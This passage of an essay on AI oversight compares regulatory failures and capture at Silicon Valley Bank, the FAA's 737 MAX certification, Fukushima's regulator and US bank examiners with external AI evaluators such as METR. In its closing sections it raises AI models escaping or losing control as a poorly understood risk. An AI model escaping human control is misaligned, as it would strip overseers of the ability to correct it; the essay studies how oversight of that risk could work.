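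Their unwillingness sometimes had causes other than capture by the firm. At Silicon Valley Bank, the pressure to hold back came largely from the Fed's own policy, which is closer to political control than to capture. The FAA may have been reluctant to ground a popular plane based on an estimate it considered uncertain. NISA is the clearest case of capture, but its ministry's interest in nuclear power would have discouraged strict rules even if TEPCO had never lobbied.

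### Why disasters are a misleading sample

Investigators studied these regulators because of disasters, such as a nuclear meltdown that led to 900 hours of hearings. Regulators don't get that scrutiny when nothing goes wrong, so inquiries can't show how often regulators defer without harm resulting, or how often they prevent harm.

Suppose reviewers defer to the firm in 900 of 1,000 reviews, and 1% of reviews end in disaster whether or not the reviewer defers. Nine of the ten disasters would follow a deferential review. Anyone who read only the inquiries into those disasters would probably conclude that deference was dangerous, although in this example it made no difference.

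The FAA delegated heavily to manufacturers throughout the 2010s, and US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights over roughly a decade. The House committee thought this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. It also recorded that Boeing stopped all MAX flights for several days in May 2017 because some engine parts might have been defective. Such precautions usually get little attention because nothing happens afterwards, and people know what Kelsey prevented only because thalidomide was sold in other countries.

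Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, so they can search 600,000 pages of records for the emails about MCAS. An FAA engineer in 2016 would have seen those emails, if at all, among many other concerns that never led to a problem.

### Two examiners for the same bank

A better test would compare reviewers on ordinary cases, as the experiment in Gujarat did. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) makes this comparison for American banks. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule set by law. Because neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is, a consistent difference between state and federal ratings probably comes from the examiners.

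American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports on a study of banks with less than $10 billion in assets, examined between 1996 and 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), and the study mainly covered banks rated 3 or better. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then undid some of those downgrades by upgrading the same banks more often.

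The federal examiners had reason to be harsher. States whose examiners were more lenient had more bank failures, and in a later version of the study, leniency towards a bank helped predict whether it would get into severe trouble. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal examiners, which suggests a stricter reviewer can change what a firm discloses.

The causes are less certain. In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues thought capture by local industry and differences in staff explained part of the gap. In the 2013 version, they pointed to state regulators' smaller resources and concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. That finding fits the mixed results from other studies of career moves. A state official who is lenient with a bank may want to protect local borrowers and have no interest in working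 there.

AI reviewers could use the same design. METR and the UK AI Security Institute could take turns assessing one developer, with the same access and the same rating scale. If one regularly gave better ratings, someone could investigate why before a disaster. But regulators examined banks thousands of times over 15 years, and AI reviewers would need a long time to produce enough ratings to separate leniency from chance.

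### How close the comparisons are to AI

Of these cases, the 737 MAX certification most closely resembles the usual review of a new AI model. In both, a company under commercial pressure updates an earlier product, and the reviewer depends on the company's employees to point out what has changed. Like Boeing's representatives, a developer's engineers can know about an alarming test result and have no duty to pass it on. But the FAA could refuse certification and ground planes. It also had detailed airworthiness rules and decades of flights, which helped its staff quantify the risk after one crash. No AI reviewer could produce a comparable estimate for loss of control.

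Bank examiners are the closest match for embedded evaluators, but examiners have capital rules and many past bank failures to guide them, and they can demand documents and impose penalties. METR has neither of these powers at Anthropic. Its one advantage is that it can publish its disagreements, subject to redaction, whereas bank ratings are confidential by law. If the New York Fed's examiners had been able to publish their conclusions, managers would have found it harder to soften them.

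Fukushima is the nearest comparison for a catastrophe with few precedents. Few recorded tsunamis had been as large as the one in 2011, so NISA, the Japanese nuclear regulator, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, could dismiss the worst estimates as speculative. People can dismiss warnings about losing control of AI in the same way, and those warnings have even less history to support them. NISA also belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the American AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. But nuclear engineers understood what would happen if seawater cut off the power to a reactor's cooling system. AI reviewers don't have an equally reliable account of how a model might escape control, so a developer can dispute both the chance of a disaster and whether the proposed safeguard would prevent it.
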